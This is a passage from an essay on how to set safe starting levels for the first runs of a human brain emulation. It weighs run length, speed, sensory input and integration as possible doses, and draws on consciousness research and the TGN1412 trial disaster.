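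But the same theory makes it dangerous to move an emulation to neuromorphic hardware, whose physical components connect to one another somewhat as neurons do, because phi could be high in such a machine. Linssen and Koene discuss running emulations on this kind of hardware. Suppose a team completed a careful escalation on ordinary servers and then moved the emulation to neuromorphic chips to save electricity, with every setting unchanged and every test giving the same result. A functionalist would see no escalation, but under integrated information theory the move could take the emulation from no experience to a great deal in one step. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* lists both integrated information theory and global workspace theory among the rival theories and reports no consensus. A simple precaution is to treat any change of hardware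 type as a new dose level, whatever the software settings.

The theories also disagree about whether running regions separately prevents them from sharing an experience. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, a thought experiment from 2022, starts with a participant who sees a green light while researchers record the firing of every neuron in her brain. They then play the recording back, forcing each neuron to fire as it did before. Since the recording now controls the firing, they can cut every connection between neurons without changing the activity. If firing is all that consciousness needs, a brain in scattered pieces would still see green. Functionalists can reply that consciousness also depends on the causal relations between neurons, which the replay has destroyed. An emulation team could face a similar problem, because the obvious way to run one region on its own is to feed it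 stored activity in place of its missing neighbours. If firing is enough, regions run this way on separate machines could share an experience that no single run contains, and the count of connected regions would not capture it.

Integration can be measured on a scale, and the low end is probably harmless, but harm need not rise steadily with integration. A run that connected the fear regions to the arousal systems before including the frontal cortex, which helps restrain fear, might be worse than either a smaller run or a complete one. In that case, the order in which the operators add parts would matter more than the number of parts.

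The hemispherotomy results suggest one order of steps, though nobody has tried it, even in animals. The operators would leave the arousal systems switched off, join the rest of the brain region by region, and check at each stage that the network stayed in slow waves. They would let the emulation wake only once the whole brain was connected, so that it was never awake with half a brain. The plan depends on slow waves being a sign of absent experience, which Colombo and colleagues claim only provisionally, and on the emulation producing them for the same reasons that a brain does. It also gives up the idea of a sliver of consciousness, since the change from sleep to waking would come all at once. Rothblatt's comparison with bringing patients out of medically induced comas fits this plan better than the one with drug doses, because doctors lower the sedation rather than wake one region at a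 time. The operators could still keep the first waking short and limit the input to the emulation during it.

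## How much the emulation lives through: run length, speed and sensory input as the dose

Operators who keep the first waking short and the surroundings quiet are limiting run length and sensory input. They also have to choose a speed. These settings determine what an emulation goes through once it is running, whereas fidelity and integration determine what kind of brain it has. Run length, speed or sensory input could each serve as the dose if, as with milligrams of a drug, investigators can measure it beforehand, rank its levels, set it low enough to have no effect, and be confident that raising it never reduces harm.

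### Run length as cumulative exposure

Run length is the subjective time from the start to the end of a run. Operators can fix it exactly because the program advances in equal steps and they can stop it after a given number. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, a ten-minute run is six million steps.

A longer run contains the shorter one. If operators start a five-minute run and a ten-minute run from the same snapshot, with the same input and random numbers, the first five minutes are identical down to the last spike. Programmers have to enforce this, because large parallel computers add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. The longer run therefore can't contain less suffering than the shorter one, so monotone harm (harm that never falls as the dose rises) holds almost by definition.

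Shorter runs limit total suffering, but they don't necessarily improve average welfare. Some patients are confused and frightened for a quarter of an hour after an anaesthetic and then feel well. If emulations woke in the same way, a protocol that ended every early run at ten minutes would give them only the confusion and fear. A committee that asked whether a run was worth having for the emulation might then prefer a longer one.

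How exposure adds up also depends on whether operators reset the emulation between runs. If they do ten runs of ten minutes and reset it each time, there are a hundred minutes of experience in total, but no copy lives for more than ten minutes. If they resume from the last snapshot each time, the total is the same, but the emulation has lived for a hundred minutes by the end. Drug developers usually test single doses first, letting the body clear the drug, and only later give repeated doses that build up. Resetting the emulation is like clearing the drug completely. The protocol should record both the emulation's age and the total experience, because harms that take time to develop depend on the age, while how much suffering there could have been depends on the total.

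### Harms that take time to appear

A short run that goes well is weak evidence that a long one will, for at least three reasons. One is numerical drift. A computer stores every voltage and concentration to a limited number of digits, so each step adds a tiny error. Most of these errors fade, because a neuron's membrane pulls its voltage back towards rest. The dangerous errors are in quantities that nothing in the model corrects. If the simulated potassium outside the cells rose by one part in a million every subjective second, it would be 0.06 percent too high after ten minutes and almost 9 percent too high after a day. In a living brain, extra potassium outside the neurons makes them fire too readily, and enough of it causes seizures.

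Learning can also make an emulation unstable. When one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them strengthens, so the second neuron fires more easily and the connection strengthens again. Living brains restrain this partly by scaling a neuron's connections up or down over hours or days. If modellers leave out this slow correction or make it too weak, the network may stay stable for minutes and then slide into constant firing. They could avoid this by switching learning off, but the emulation would then be unable to form lasting memories. Clive Wearing, a British musician who lost that ability after a brain infection in 1985, filled diaries with entries announcing that he had just woken up for the first time. An emulation in his condition might fare badly even if it were safe from seizures.

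Isolation may harm an emulation even if the model has no faults. An emulation with nobody to talk to may cope for an hour but not for a month. If staff left one running at 100 times real time from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, it would spend about 250 days alone.

### Whether a run can be too short to contain experience

A short enough run would be harmless if it contained no experience, and research on vision gives some idea of how short that would be. *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, 2019) describes experiments with a display in which two streams of vertical lines spread outwards from a central point. If the lower half of one line is shifted slightly to the side, viewers see the same shift in every line of that stream. If two lines are shifted, viewers can't report the shifts separately, because the brain has already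 combined them.

The combining goes on for about 290 to 450 milliseconds, depending on the person and the display. When the two shifts are further apart than that, people see both. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which two lines shifted in opposite directions appeared for 60 milliseconds altogether, and people saw a single line. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head could still change which shift dominated when it came as much as 400 milliseconds after the lines, so the brain can't have settled on a percept before then. *All in Good Time* (Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig, 2020) reviews results of this kind and concludes that the brain processes a scene continuously and unconsciously for up to almost half a second, and then the result becomes conscious all at once.

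The newest evidence comes from *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci, 2026). The team recorded the EEG of 18 people watching the spreading lines and trained software to decode the recordings. About 200 milliseconds after a shifted line appeared, the software could detect it from activity at the back of the head, even when the viewer never saw it as a separate event. Activity related to what people reported seeing came at roughly 400 to 600 milliseconds, nearer the top of the head. The team warns that this later signal might reflect the decision about what to report, and that neither signal can be used to tell when the experience happened.

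If Herzog's group is right, a run of 200 milliseconds might contain no visual experience. Others think the minimum is much lower. The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen, reviewing the 2020 paper for Inference (2022), accepts the data but thinks people form about ten percepts a second. He thinks each percept is conscious within about 100 milliseconds and can be overwritten for another half-second or so while the brain fixes it in memory. He compares this with an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, were handed the other photograph by sleight of hand, and mostly didn't notice. Their first experience was real, but later input replaced it. Herzog and his co-authors grant that they can't exclude conscious contents "too short for report and memorization". *What Happens in a Moment* puts perceptual moments at 25 to 45 milliseconds.

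The limit also depends on the theory of consciousness. Local theories hold that a person is conscious of a feature once the sensory areas of the brain represent it well enough, which could happen early. Michel and Doerig, in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, argue that the long delays count against such theories. A committee that still found a local theory plausible would have to set a much shorter limit. Both sides accept some delay, since signals take 50 or 60 milliseconds just to travel from the eye to the visual cortex (Michel, 2020).

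VanRullen's reading seems safer for a protocol, because pain matters even if nobody remembers it. But even a correct figure for vision may not transfer to emulations. The experiments measure how long a new stimulus takes to become conscious in someone who is already awake, not how long an unconscious brain takes to become conscious. Neuroscience News' *Is Consciousness Continuous or Discrete?* lists the trigger for the unconscious stage among the questions that the 2020 theory leaves open. Pain and dread may also take a different amount of time than vision to become conscious.

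A scan of a dead brain records its wiring but not its electrical activity, so modellers have to choose the emulation's starting voltages. Simulated networks often fire in an unnatural burst while they settle, and researchers normally discard the first few hundred milliseconds. In a human emulation, the discarded part might be somebody's first experience. Operators could avoid repeating the burst by saving a snapshot once the network had settled and starting later runs from there. Those runs would begin with processing already under way, so a percept might arrive almost immediately.

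Short runs also add up if each one resumes where the last ended. Ten such runs of 100 milliseconds go through the same states as one run of a second. On a functionalist view they contain the same experience, so a limit on run length protects the emulation only if the operators reset it between runs.

Runs short enough to be harmless are not much use. A very short run can show that the software doesn't crash, but not whether the emulation is asleep or distressed. A single slow wave of the kind that marks deep sleep lasts from half a second to two seconds, so by the time staff could recognise one, the run would have passed even Herzog's estimate. Any run long enough for investigators to learn something about the emulation's state is therefore long enough to hurt it.

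### Which clock counts

Unless an emulation runs in real time, the subjective length of a run differs from its length on the wall clock. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain, so that one second on the wall clock is about 17 minutes for the upload. They ask whether doctors should treat such an upload before a human in equal pain, because each second of delay lasts longer for the upload. They propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time: where the length of an experience matters morally, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They say that they are stating the principle without arguing for it.

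Many people who write about digital minds assume, in some form, that a mind run faster has more experience per minute of clock time. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024) draw on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in *Digital Minds* to note that fast hardware could fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* applies similar reasoning to animals and concludes that songbirds and honey bees probably suffer more per minute of clock time than comparable animals whose experience runs more slowly.

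The main critic, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, argues in *Welfare and felt duration* (2023) and a shorter summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, that nobody has explained what felt duration is in a way that makes it matter for its own sake. One theory ties it to the pace of conscious thought relative to outside events, so that an event feels long when many thoughts accompany it. Mogensen finds this plausible as psychology, but he can't see why the relative pace of someone's thoughts should make a pain worse. Another theory is that experience is divided into frames, like a film, and that an event with more frames feels longer. The number of frames could matter if they were bursts of pain with gaps between them, because more frames would fill more of the time with pain. But then the pain would be worse because it took up more clock time,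 not because it felt longer.

Defenders of the principle usually reply that if operators run the same simulated person at half speed, she can't tell the difference, so her pain can't be any worse. Mogensen denies that pains are equally bad whenever the sufferer can't tell them apart. Suppose two pains feel exactly the same at every instant, but one lasts a second and the other two seconds. Each instant of the short pain can be paired with an instant of the long one that feels the same. On a definition he considers plausible, this makes the two pains subjectively indistinguishable, even though the longer one is surely worse.

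Mogensen's example does not settle the question for emulations. In ordinary life, a brain that hurts for two seconds does twice as much processing as one that hurts for one. A slowed emulation goes through the same steps with longer waits between them. One reader of Mogensen's summary argued that these waits may be no more a part of the experience than a period of unconsciousness. If so, running at half speed adds no pain. Mogensen's argument assumes that the experience fills the whole interval, and nobody knows whether it does.

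He sees a 10 to 30 percent chance that the rate of experience differs between animals in a way that matters morally, but he calls his view unstable and allows that a faster rate might bring other changes that do matter, such as more intense feeling. Jason Schukraft of Rethink Priorities put the chance of a morally relevant difference at 70 percent in 2020. Both estimates leave too much doubt for a protocol to rely on one clock alone.

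### Reaction time multiplied by speed

Suppose that subjective time is what counts, and that an emulation begins to suffer during a run. The staff need some time to notice, decide and press the button. Until they do, the emulation goes on suffering at its own rate, so

subjective suffering before the stop = reaction time × speed factor

If a person takes one minute to react and the emulation runs at 100 times real time, the emulation suffers for 100 subjective minutes, unless the run ends sooner. A run of ten subjective minutes at that speed ends after six seconds on the wall clock, long before a person could react, so the emulation suffers for all ten minutes.

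Slowing the run helps if staff notice the harm, but if they don't, slowing it may make things worse on Mogensen's view. The table shows a run planned to last ten subjective minutes, in which suffering starts immediately and staff take one minute to react.

| Speed factor | Suffering if staff notice: subjective time | Suffering if staff notice: clock time | Suffering if nobody notices: subjective time | Suffering if nobody notices: clock time |
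|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 2 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 6 seconds |

Slow running is never worse and is often much better if subjective time counts, but if clock time counts, it turns ten minutes of unnoticed misery into more than five hours. The two measures match only when the emulation runs at real time. A planner who is unsure which one counts could run the emulation slowly and cap the length of the run on both clocks, which keeps the worst entries in the table small.

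The formula slightly underestimates how long an emulation could suffer in a slow run, because part of the reaction time is fixed in subjective time. If the monitoring software needs ten subjective seconds of brain activity to recognise distress, and a person then takes 50 seconds to act, the emulation suffers for 10 + 50 × *speed factor* subjective seconds. At 1/32 of real time that is almost 12 seconds, and slowing the run further cannot bring it below ten. At 100 times real time it is 84 minutes, if the run lasts that long.

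### How fast simulations run now

The largest brain simulations run slower than real time. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. It needed about 32 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity. At the end of 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a human-sized network of 86 billion highly simplified neurons, which ran 65 to 120 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the mouse simulation's speed, a fifteen-minute waking would take eight hours.

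Small networks can run faster. Kauth and colleagues (2023) built special hardware that runs a standard model of the roughly 80,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex at 20 times real time. Speed and integration therefore interact, because an isolated patch of cortex might run much faster than real time, while a whole human brain on the same technology would run very slowly.

The first human emulation would probably run slowly whether or not its operators wanted it to, so it would experience only a second or two if they took a minute to react to a problem. But operators who keep a snapshot could run it again twenty years later on faster computers. A protocol that relies on slow hardware for safety would also need an explicit speed limit that stays with the snapshot.

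Speed easily passes the first two tests for a dose but fails the third. No speed above zero is harmless in itself, since a slowed emulation goes through the same experiences as a fast one. Speed is more like the rate of an infusion. With a slow drip, the patient has received less of the drug by the time something goes wrong, but the bag holds the same amount.

Slow running also has a drawback for the emulation. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports on a talk in which Anders Sandberg raised "time-rate rights", asking whether a human emulation may claim to live in real time so that it can deal properly with people outside. An emulation running at 1/32 of real time would hear a visitor's speech 32 times too fast. Staff could record the speech and play it back at the right pace, but a conversation that lasted ten minutes for the emulation would take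 the visitor more than five hours. BioEdge's summary of Sandberg's 2014 paper also raises the question of whether emulations could demand to be run from time to time. The claim to real time seems weak for an emulation in a first test lasting a few minutes, particularly if the donor agreed to slow running in advance. It would get stronger as runs grew longer, and it seems strong for an emulation that has a life to lead.

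### Why little input is not a low dose

Sensory input has no safe minimum dose to start from, because receiving none is an unusual and sometimes frightening state for a human brain. Operators could begin in darkness and silence, then add a dim light, a voice and a room, but less stimulation would not necessarily mean less distress.

The best-known early study of sensory deprivation was by Bexton, Heron and Scott at McGill University in 1954. They paid 22 male students to lie on a bed in a small cubicle, wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs that blocked most patterned sight and touch. Few lasted longer than two or three days, and some had hallucinations.

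Later work showed that the effects can start within minutes. In *The Psychotomimetic Effects of Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (2009), Mason and Brady put 19 healthy volunteers, one at a time, in a dark, soundproofed chamber for 15 minutes. The volunteers were chosen because they had scored either very high or very low on a questionnaire about proneness to hallucinations. Both groups reported more psychosis-like experiences afterwards than before, and the hallucination-prone group reported more perceptual disturbance. Five of the 19 reported seeing faces, and two reported feeling an evil presence. In *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (2015), Daniel and Mason repeated the experiment for about 25 minutes with 24 hallucination-prone volunteers and 22 others. The experiences again increased in both groups. Proneness to hallucinations was the best predictor of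 the size of the increase, and anxiety at the time also contributed.

These studies were small and relied on questionnaires, and the volunteers may have reported what they thought the experimenters wanted. Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe tested that possibility in 1964 by leaving 20 people alone for four hours in an ordinary room, without sensory deprivation. Half of them had first been through a medical interview, seen a tray of emergency drugs and been given a panic button. That half had more of the classic deprivation symptoms than the other half, so expectation alone can evidently produce some of these symptoms. This doesn't make the symptoms less of a concern for an emulation, which would wake up knowing that it was the first of its kind and that strangers were monitoring it for signs of distress.

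The evidence on the other side comes mostly from floatation, in which people lie in warm salt water in the dark. Feinstein and colleagues (2018) had 50 patients with anxiety and stress-related disorders float for one hour, and their anxiety fell sharply. The patients knew what treatment they were getting, so some of the benefit may again come from expectation. They had also chosen to float, could get out whenever they liked, and could feel themselves breathing. Low input seems to be restful because of these conditions, and an emulation in a dark, silent run might have none of them.

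The emulation might not even have a body. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) includes an adequate virtual or real embodiment in its definition of whole brain emulation. A Gizmodo article goes further, claiming that an emulated brain couldn't function without a body and surroundings. That is probably too strong, because people dream vividly with very little sensory input. The greater worry is how the brain would respond to the missing signals, since many nerves also convey information by not firing.

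Leaving an emulation's sensory inputs off could distress it. Pressure sensors in the arteries of the neck fire faster when blood pressure rises. If their signal drops to zero, the brainstem reacts as it would to massive bleeding, and people who bleed heavily often feel dread. Someone whose brain is driving the lungs to breathe, but gets no signal that they are moving, can feel that they are suffocating. Most people who lose a limb go on feeling it, and many feel pain in it. An emulation without a body would lack the signals from every limb and organ. Operators could safely leave pain inputs off, because most pain fibres are silent when nothing is wrong.

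A simulated body therefore has to supply the signals of a healthy body at rest, such as a steady heartbeat, slow breathing and the pressure of a mattress on the back. It has to run on the emulation's clock, so that breathing doesn't seem too slow to the emulation when operators raise the speed. The lowest sensible level of input is something like lying in a quiet, dimly lit room with a familiar voice available. Higher levels add things to do. Gizmodo's article suggests that a virtual world might be too boring, in which case operators would have to enrich it for the emulation's own good. As with oxygen, harm probably falls as the dose rises from zero, stays low for a while, and rises again once the dose becomes overwhelming, so a trial should start at the level of the quiet room rather than with no input.

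### The five candidates compared

None of the five passes every test. Run length comes closest.

| Candidate | Can staff measure it before the run? | Do its levels have a clear order? | Is there a harmless low end? | Does harm never fall as it rises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Mostly no, since most tests need a running emulation | Only for one component at a time | Perhaps, if a badly broken emulation is silent | Doubtful, since partial fidelity may be the worst |
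| Integration | Yes | Yes, if each level contains the one before | Probably, for small pieces left unstimulated | Doubtful, since it depends on the order of joining |
| Run length | Yes | Yes | Only for runs too short to teach anything | Yes for total suffering, no for average welfare |
| Speed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for suffering before a stop, no if clock time counts |
| Sensory input | Partly | Only if each level adds to the one before | No | No |

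A reasonable plan would be to fix fidelity in advance, keep speed low and input at the quiet room, and raise run length. But operators can't treat run length alone as the dose, as a doctor treats milligrams, because the effect of a minute on an emulation depends on the other settings. Fifteen minutes in a comfortable simulated room is a very different exposure from fifteen minutes without a body. A whole brain held in slow-wave sleep might safely run for hours, while the same brain awake should perhaps run for only two minutes. Each dose level therefore has to specify every setting, for example a whole brain built to a stated fidelity, awake, at 1/32 of real time, in a quiet room with a resting body, for two subjective minutes.

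Levels of this kind can't always be ranked. A committee can call one level higher than another if it is at least as high on every setting whose direction of harm is known, and higher on one. But one level might be ten subjective minutes at real time and another five subjective minutes at ten times real time, both in the same room. The second run would end after thirty seconds, before staff with a one-minute reaction time could stop it. If the emulation suffers from the start and the staff notice, it would suffer for one subjective minute at the first level and five at the second. If they don't notice, it would suffer for ten at the first and five at the second. Which level is higher therefore depends on how good the staff are at noticing. Trials that give patients two drugs at once have the same ranking problem, and the rules for going up have to allow for it.

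## Setting the first and lowest level

A dose escalation protocol needs a starting level, and there are no earlier human emulation runs to base it on. Developers of new drugs face the same problem and have three ways to choose a first dose. They can find a dose that leaves animals unharmed and go well below it, start at the estimated smallest dose that would have any effect in a person, or give a trace so small that it should do nothing. Drug companies relied mostly on the animal method until 2006, when six healthy men in a London trial ended up in intensive care.

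### Working down from a harmless animal dose

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) gives the standard version of the animal method, for trials in healthy adults. For each species they test, toxicologists find the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harm compared with untreated animals. They convert it to a human dose, usually by assuming that equal amounts per square metre of body surface do equal harm. They use the lowest of these human doses, unless they know that another species resembles people better, and divide the chosen dose by a safety factor, normally ten.

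Suppose rats tolerate 50 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The conversion factor for rats is 6.2, so the equivalent human dose is 50 ÷ 6.2, or about 8 mg/kg. Dividing by ten gives 0.8 mg/kg, which is 48 mg for a 60 kg person. Investigators may start lower but should not start higher.

The safety factor allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than animals, and for harms that are hard to detect in animals, such as headache, muscle pain and mental disturbance. The factor is ten by convention, but the FDA advises a larger one in cases such as a drug that acts on a target untested in people, harm that is irreversible or comes without warning, damage to the central nervous system, and animal models of limited use. Companies testing cancer drugs on patients may start much closer to the harmful range, commonly at a tenth of the dose that severely harms one rodent in ten.

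### Six men at Northwick Park

TGN1412 was an antibody made for the German company TeGenero. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and switched them on without the signal they normally need first. In animals it mainly multiplied the T cells that restrain immune reactions, so the company hoped to treat autoimmune disease with it. Monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg. According to slides published by PMDA, Japan's drug regulator, the first human dose was 500 times lower, at 0.1 mg/kg. The next doses in the protocol were 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg.

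The trial began at 8 a.m. on 13 March 2006 in a private research unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Eight healthy men took part, six on the drug and two on placebo. The staff started the infusions ten minutes apart, and the sixth man to receive the drug got it at 9 a.m. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), by the hospital doctors who later treated the men, reports that five of them developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. The first man probably did not complain before 8:50, and by then the staff were already starting on the fifth. Waiting a few hours after the first man's infusion would probably have spared the others.

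The men then developed back pain, vomiting, diarrhoea and fevers of about 40°C, and after about four hours their blood pressure fell. Their immune cells were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that drive inflammation. Twelve hours after his infusion, one man was so short of oxygen that he needed a ventilator. The doctors feared that the others would also deteriorate and moved all of them to intensive care by the sixteenth hour. All six had lung damage, failing kidneys and disordered blood clotting. Two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days. Everyone survived, but the worst affected man lost parts of his fingers and toes.

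Regulators found no contamination in the batch and no error in how staff had prepared or given it. Science Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that the official inquiry concluded the antibody had caused the storm by acting on its intended target.

### Why the monkeys misled

TeGenero had reasons to trust its monkey tests. In *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, researchers sequenced the gene for CD28 in 25 macaques and found that the part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human version. The antibody also bound to monkey and human T cells about equally well. But monkey cells did not show the rise in calcium that marks T cell activation.

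The most likely explanation is that humans and macaques had the receptor on different cells. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that the cells that release cytokines in response to TGN1412 are mostly effector memory T cells, which have already fought an infection and react quickly to the next one. Human cells of this type keep the receptor, CD28, but macaque cells lose it as they mature. Laboratory mice and rats have very few of these cells because they live in clean cages and are never exposed to the infections that produce them. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, instead attributes the different reactions to a subtle difference in the receptor itself. The sequencing is evidence against a difference in the outer part of the receptor, but the monkeys did differ from humans in the part that crosses the cell membrane. The review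 also notes that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) also criticised TeGenero for repeatedly treating the absence of a visible effect as grounds to proceed. If a harm appears in none of *n* subjects, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 30 percent for ten animals. The criticism is fair, but testing more monkeys would not have prevented the disaster, because their cells could not produce the reaction. Tests on the right human cells in a dish might have prevented it.

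### Starting at the smallest effect, or below it

The inquiry, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, delivered its final report in December 2006. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) lists a conservative approach to dosing among its main themes. For drugs like TGN1412, the inquiry wanted developers to work from the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, estimated from everything known about the drug, including tests on human cells.

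For an antibody, the calculation usually turns on receptor occupancy, the share of the target receptors that the drug has bound. If *C* is the concentration of the drug and *K* is the concentration at which half the receptors are bound, then

occupancy = *C* / (*C* + *K*)

Jennifer Sims, in slides published by the European Medicines Agency, calculated that about 0.001 mg/kg of TGN1412 would bind 10 percent of the receptors, a common threshold for a first dose. Occupancy is 10 percent when *C* is a ninth of *K*. The men received a hundred times as much, so if concentration rises in proportion to dose, *C* was about 11 times *K* and occupancy was about 92 percent. The inquiry estimated 86 to 91 percent. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported laboratory measurements of roughly 45 to 80 percent, still far above 10 percent.

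In 2007 the European Medicines Agency added this method to its guidance for high-risk drugs. If different methods gave different starting doses, companies were to use the lowest unless they could justify a higher one. The agency widened the guidance in 2017. A healthy volunteer's first exposure should now normally stay below the level expected to have a pharmacological effect. A Russian trial later tested TGN1412 again under a new name. Its volunteers started at about a thousandth of the London dose and had no cytokine storm.

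The third method is a microdose, given in a phase 0 study. A microdose is less than a hundredth of the dose expected to have an effect and no more than 100 micrograms, an amount that sensitive instruments can still trace through the body. The study shows how people absorb and clear the drug and whether it reaches its target organ, but gives almost no information about whether larger doses are safe. For proteins the upper limit is 30 nanomoles, which for an antibody is about 4.5 mg, more than half of what each man at Northwick Park received. That limit alone would therefore not have protected the men, and the hundredth rule works only if the estimate of the smallest active dose is correct.

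The methods give very different starting doses for TGN1412:

| Basis for the first dose | Dose per kg | For a man of 80 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless monkey dose, converted by weight, divided by 10 | 5 mg | 400 mg |
| Harmless monkey dose, converted by body surface, divided by 10 | 1.6 mg | 129 mg |
| Dose given in London | 0.1 mg | 8 mg |
| Dose that binds 10 percent of receptors | 0.001 mg | 0.08 mg |
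| Microdose, at a hundredth of the dose above | 0.00001 mg | 0.0008 mg |

The top row follows an exception in the FDA's guidance that tells developers to convert animal doses of very large intravenous proteins to human doses by body weight. By that calculation, TeGenero's starting dose was fifty times lower than it had to be. The FDA also recommends comparing the result with the smallest active dose, particularly for drugs such as antibodies, and that comparison would have shown the danger.

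### The three methods applied to emulations

Nobody seems to have adapted any of these methods to emulations. In a rough version of the animal method, if emulated macaques had run awake in a suitable virtual setting for 60 subjective minutes without visible distress, a designer could divide by ten and start the first human at six minutes.

That calculation skips a step, because emulation has no counterpart to the body-surface conversion. Nobody knows how many minutes of human experience carry the same risk as an hour of a macaque's. Dividing by ten also makes sense only for run length, since a tenth of the sensory input or fidelity could be worse than the full amount. Even a tenth of the run length may not be much safer, because the shortened run still includes waking up, which might be the worst part. The first human emulation would also meet nearly all the FDA's conditions for a safety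 factor above ten, including a new target, possible harm to the nervous system and animal models of limited use.

The smallest-effect method requires finding the lowest level at which an emulation might experience anything. For TGN1412, toxicologists could calculate the equivalent level from measurements of how strongly the antibody bound to human cells. For an emulation, they would need a theory of consciousness, and the theories conflict. A committee could borrow the European rule by working out the level under each theory it takes seriously and using the lowest. Based on the perceptual evidence, that means a run of less than about a tenth of a second.

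Human tissue could partly substitute for the missing measurement. Epilepsy surgeons sometimes give laboratories small pieces of living cortex, and researchers can record from the cells in a dish before mapping their wiring. Modellers could then emulate the same piece and compare the emulation with the recordings. This would test the models on human cells, which is the kind of evidence TeGenero lacked, but it would not show whether the emulation feels anything.

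A microdose, at a hundredth of a tenth of a second, would be a run of one millisecond, or ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds each. A neuron that fires five times a second has a one in 200 chance of firing in that time, and a signal takes most of a millisecond to cross a single synapse. Like a phase 0 study, the run would show how the system handles the dose, including whether the computers can hold the model and keep its parts synchronized, but not whether a higher dose is tolerable.

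### What emulated animals could show

The Royal Statistical Society's working party proposed rating each preclinical experiment on how well it measures what it should and how well its results carry over to people, with the lower rating as the overall one. Emulations of different animals would get low ratings for different reasons. A fly emulation could score fairly well on measurement, because researchers can compare it with thousands of living flies, but poorly on relevance to people. A primate emulation would be more relevant but much harder to check.

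Emulated flies could still expose faults in the method. Real flies with the *bang senseless* mutation, which alters their sodium channels, have seizures when someone jolts their vial. With a more detailed emulation than anyone has yet built, researchers could make the same change and see whether the altered fly has seizures and an unaltered one does not. They could also run an emulated fly for simulated weeks to see how long the model stays stable. These are engineering results, but human emulations would depend on the same software and much of the same numerical method.

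An emulated mouse could show much more about welfare. Mice sleep, respond to anaesthetics much as people do, and narrow their eyes when they are in pain. Researchers can also detect pain that an animal doesn't show. They give it a painkiller in one of two rooms, choosing a drug that healthy animals don't find pleasant, and see whether the animal comes to prefer that room. If an emulated mouse learned to prefer the room with the simulated painkiller, it had probably been in pain. The team could then look for the fault before anyone ran a human emulation.

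Emulated macaques might show how quickly isolation does damage and whether company repairs it. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant macaques alone, and many of them rocked, clutched themselves and bit their own limbs. But if Sandberg is right that an emulated animal should have the same protection as the animal it copies, isolating emulated macaques would be as hard to approve as Harlow's work would be today. European law allows experiments on great apes only in exceptional cases.

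Animals can't show investigators what it is like to learn that one is a copy and that the original has died, or to fear deletion. Despair in people often rests on such beliefs about the future, and investigators can learn little about them from a listless monkey. Animals also can't show whether an emulation's language works. A language fault might leave a human emulation able to understand its visitors but unable to answer, as happens to some people after a stroke.

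The monkeys used to test TGN1412 matched people at the receptor and in how strongly the drug bound to it, and differed only in later steps of the response. Fear may be similar. Mice and people share much of the circuitry that produces a fast heartbeat and freezing, but a mouse doesn't go on to think about what those feelings mean for the rest of its life. A safety factor of ten allows for humans being ten times more sensitive than mice, but it can't correct for a kind of harm that mice don't have.

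### Sandberg's circularity

In his 2014 paper on the ethics of emulation, Sandberg hoped that emulated animals might one day replace living ones in experiments. But researchers can develop accurate animal emulations only through animal experiments, because they have to record living brains, scan dead ones and compare each emulation with real animals. Developing the emulations would therefore increase the use of laboratory animals for a long time.

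This is an ethical problem, and it also weakens the evidence. A calm emulated mouse may be calm because it is well, or because the model leaves out whatever would have distressed it. To tell the difference, researchers have to do something that would distress a real mouse and check that the emulated one reacts. Toxicologists do much the same when they raise the dose until some animals fall ill, which shows that the study could have detected harm. If a faithful emulated mouse feels pain, researchers hurt it by running this test.

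Sandberg's circularity can be less of an obstacle than it looks. Researchers could use mild stimuli that committees already allow on living mice, and they could reuse recordings other laboratories made for other purposes. Running the same scan repeatedly would also spare living animals, but thirty runs from one scan are evidence about one mouse, so they would count as a single subject under the 3/*n* rule. The circularity is a reason to plan the animal work carefully, but it doesn't show that emulated animals can never provide evidence.

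### Four candidates for the first human run

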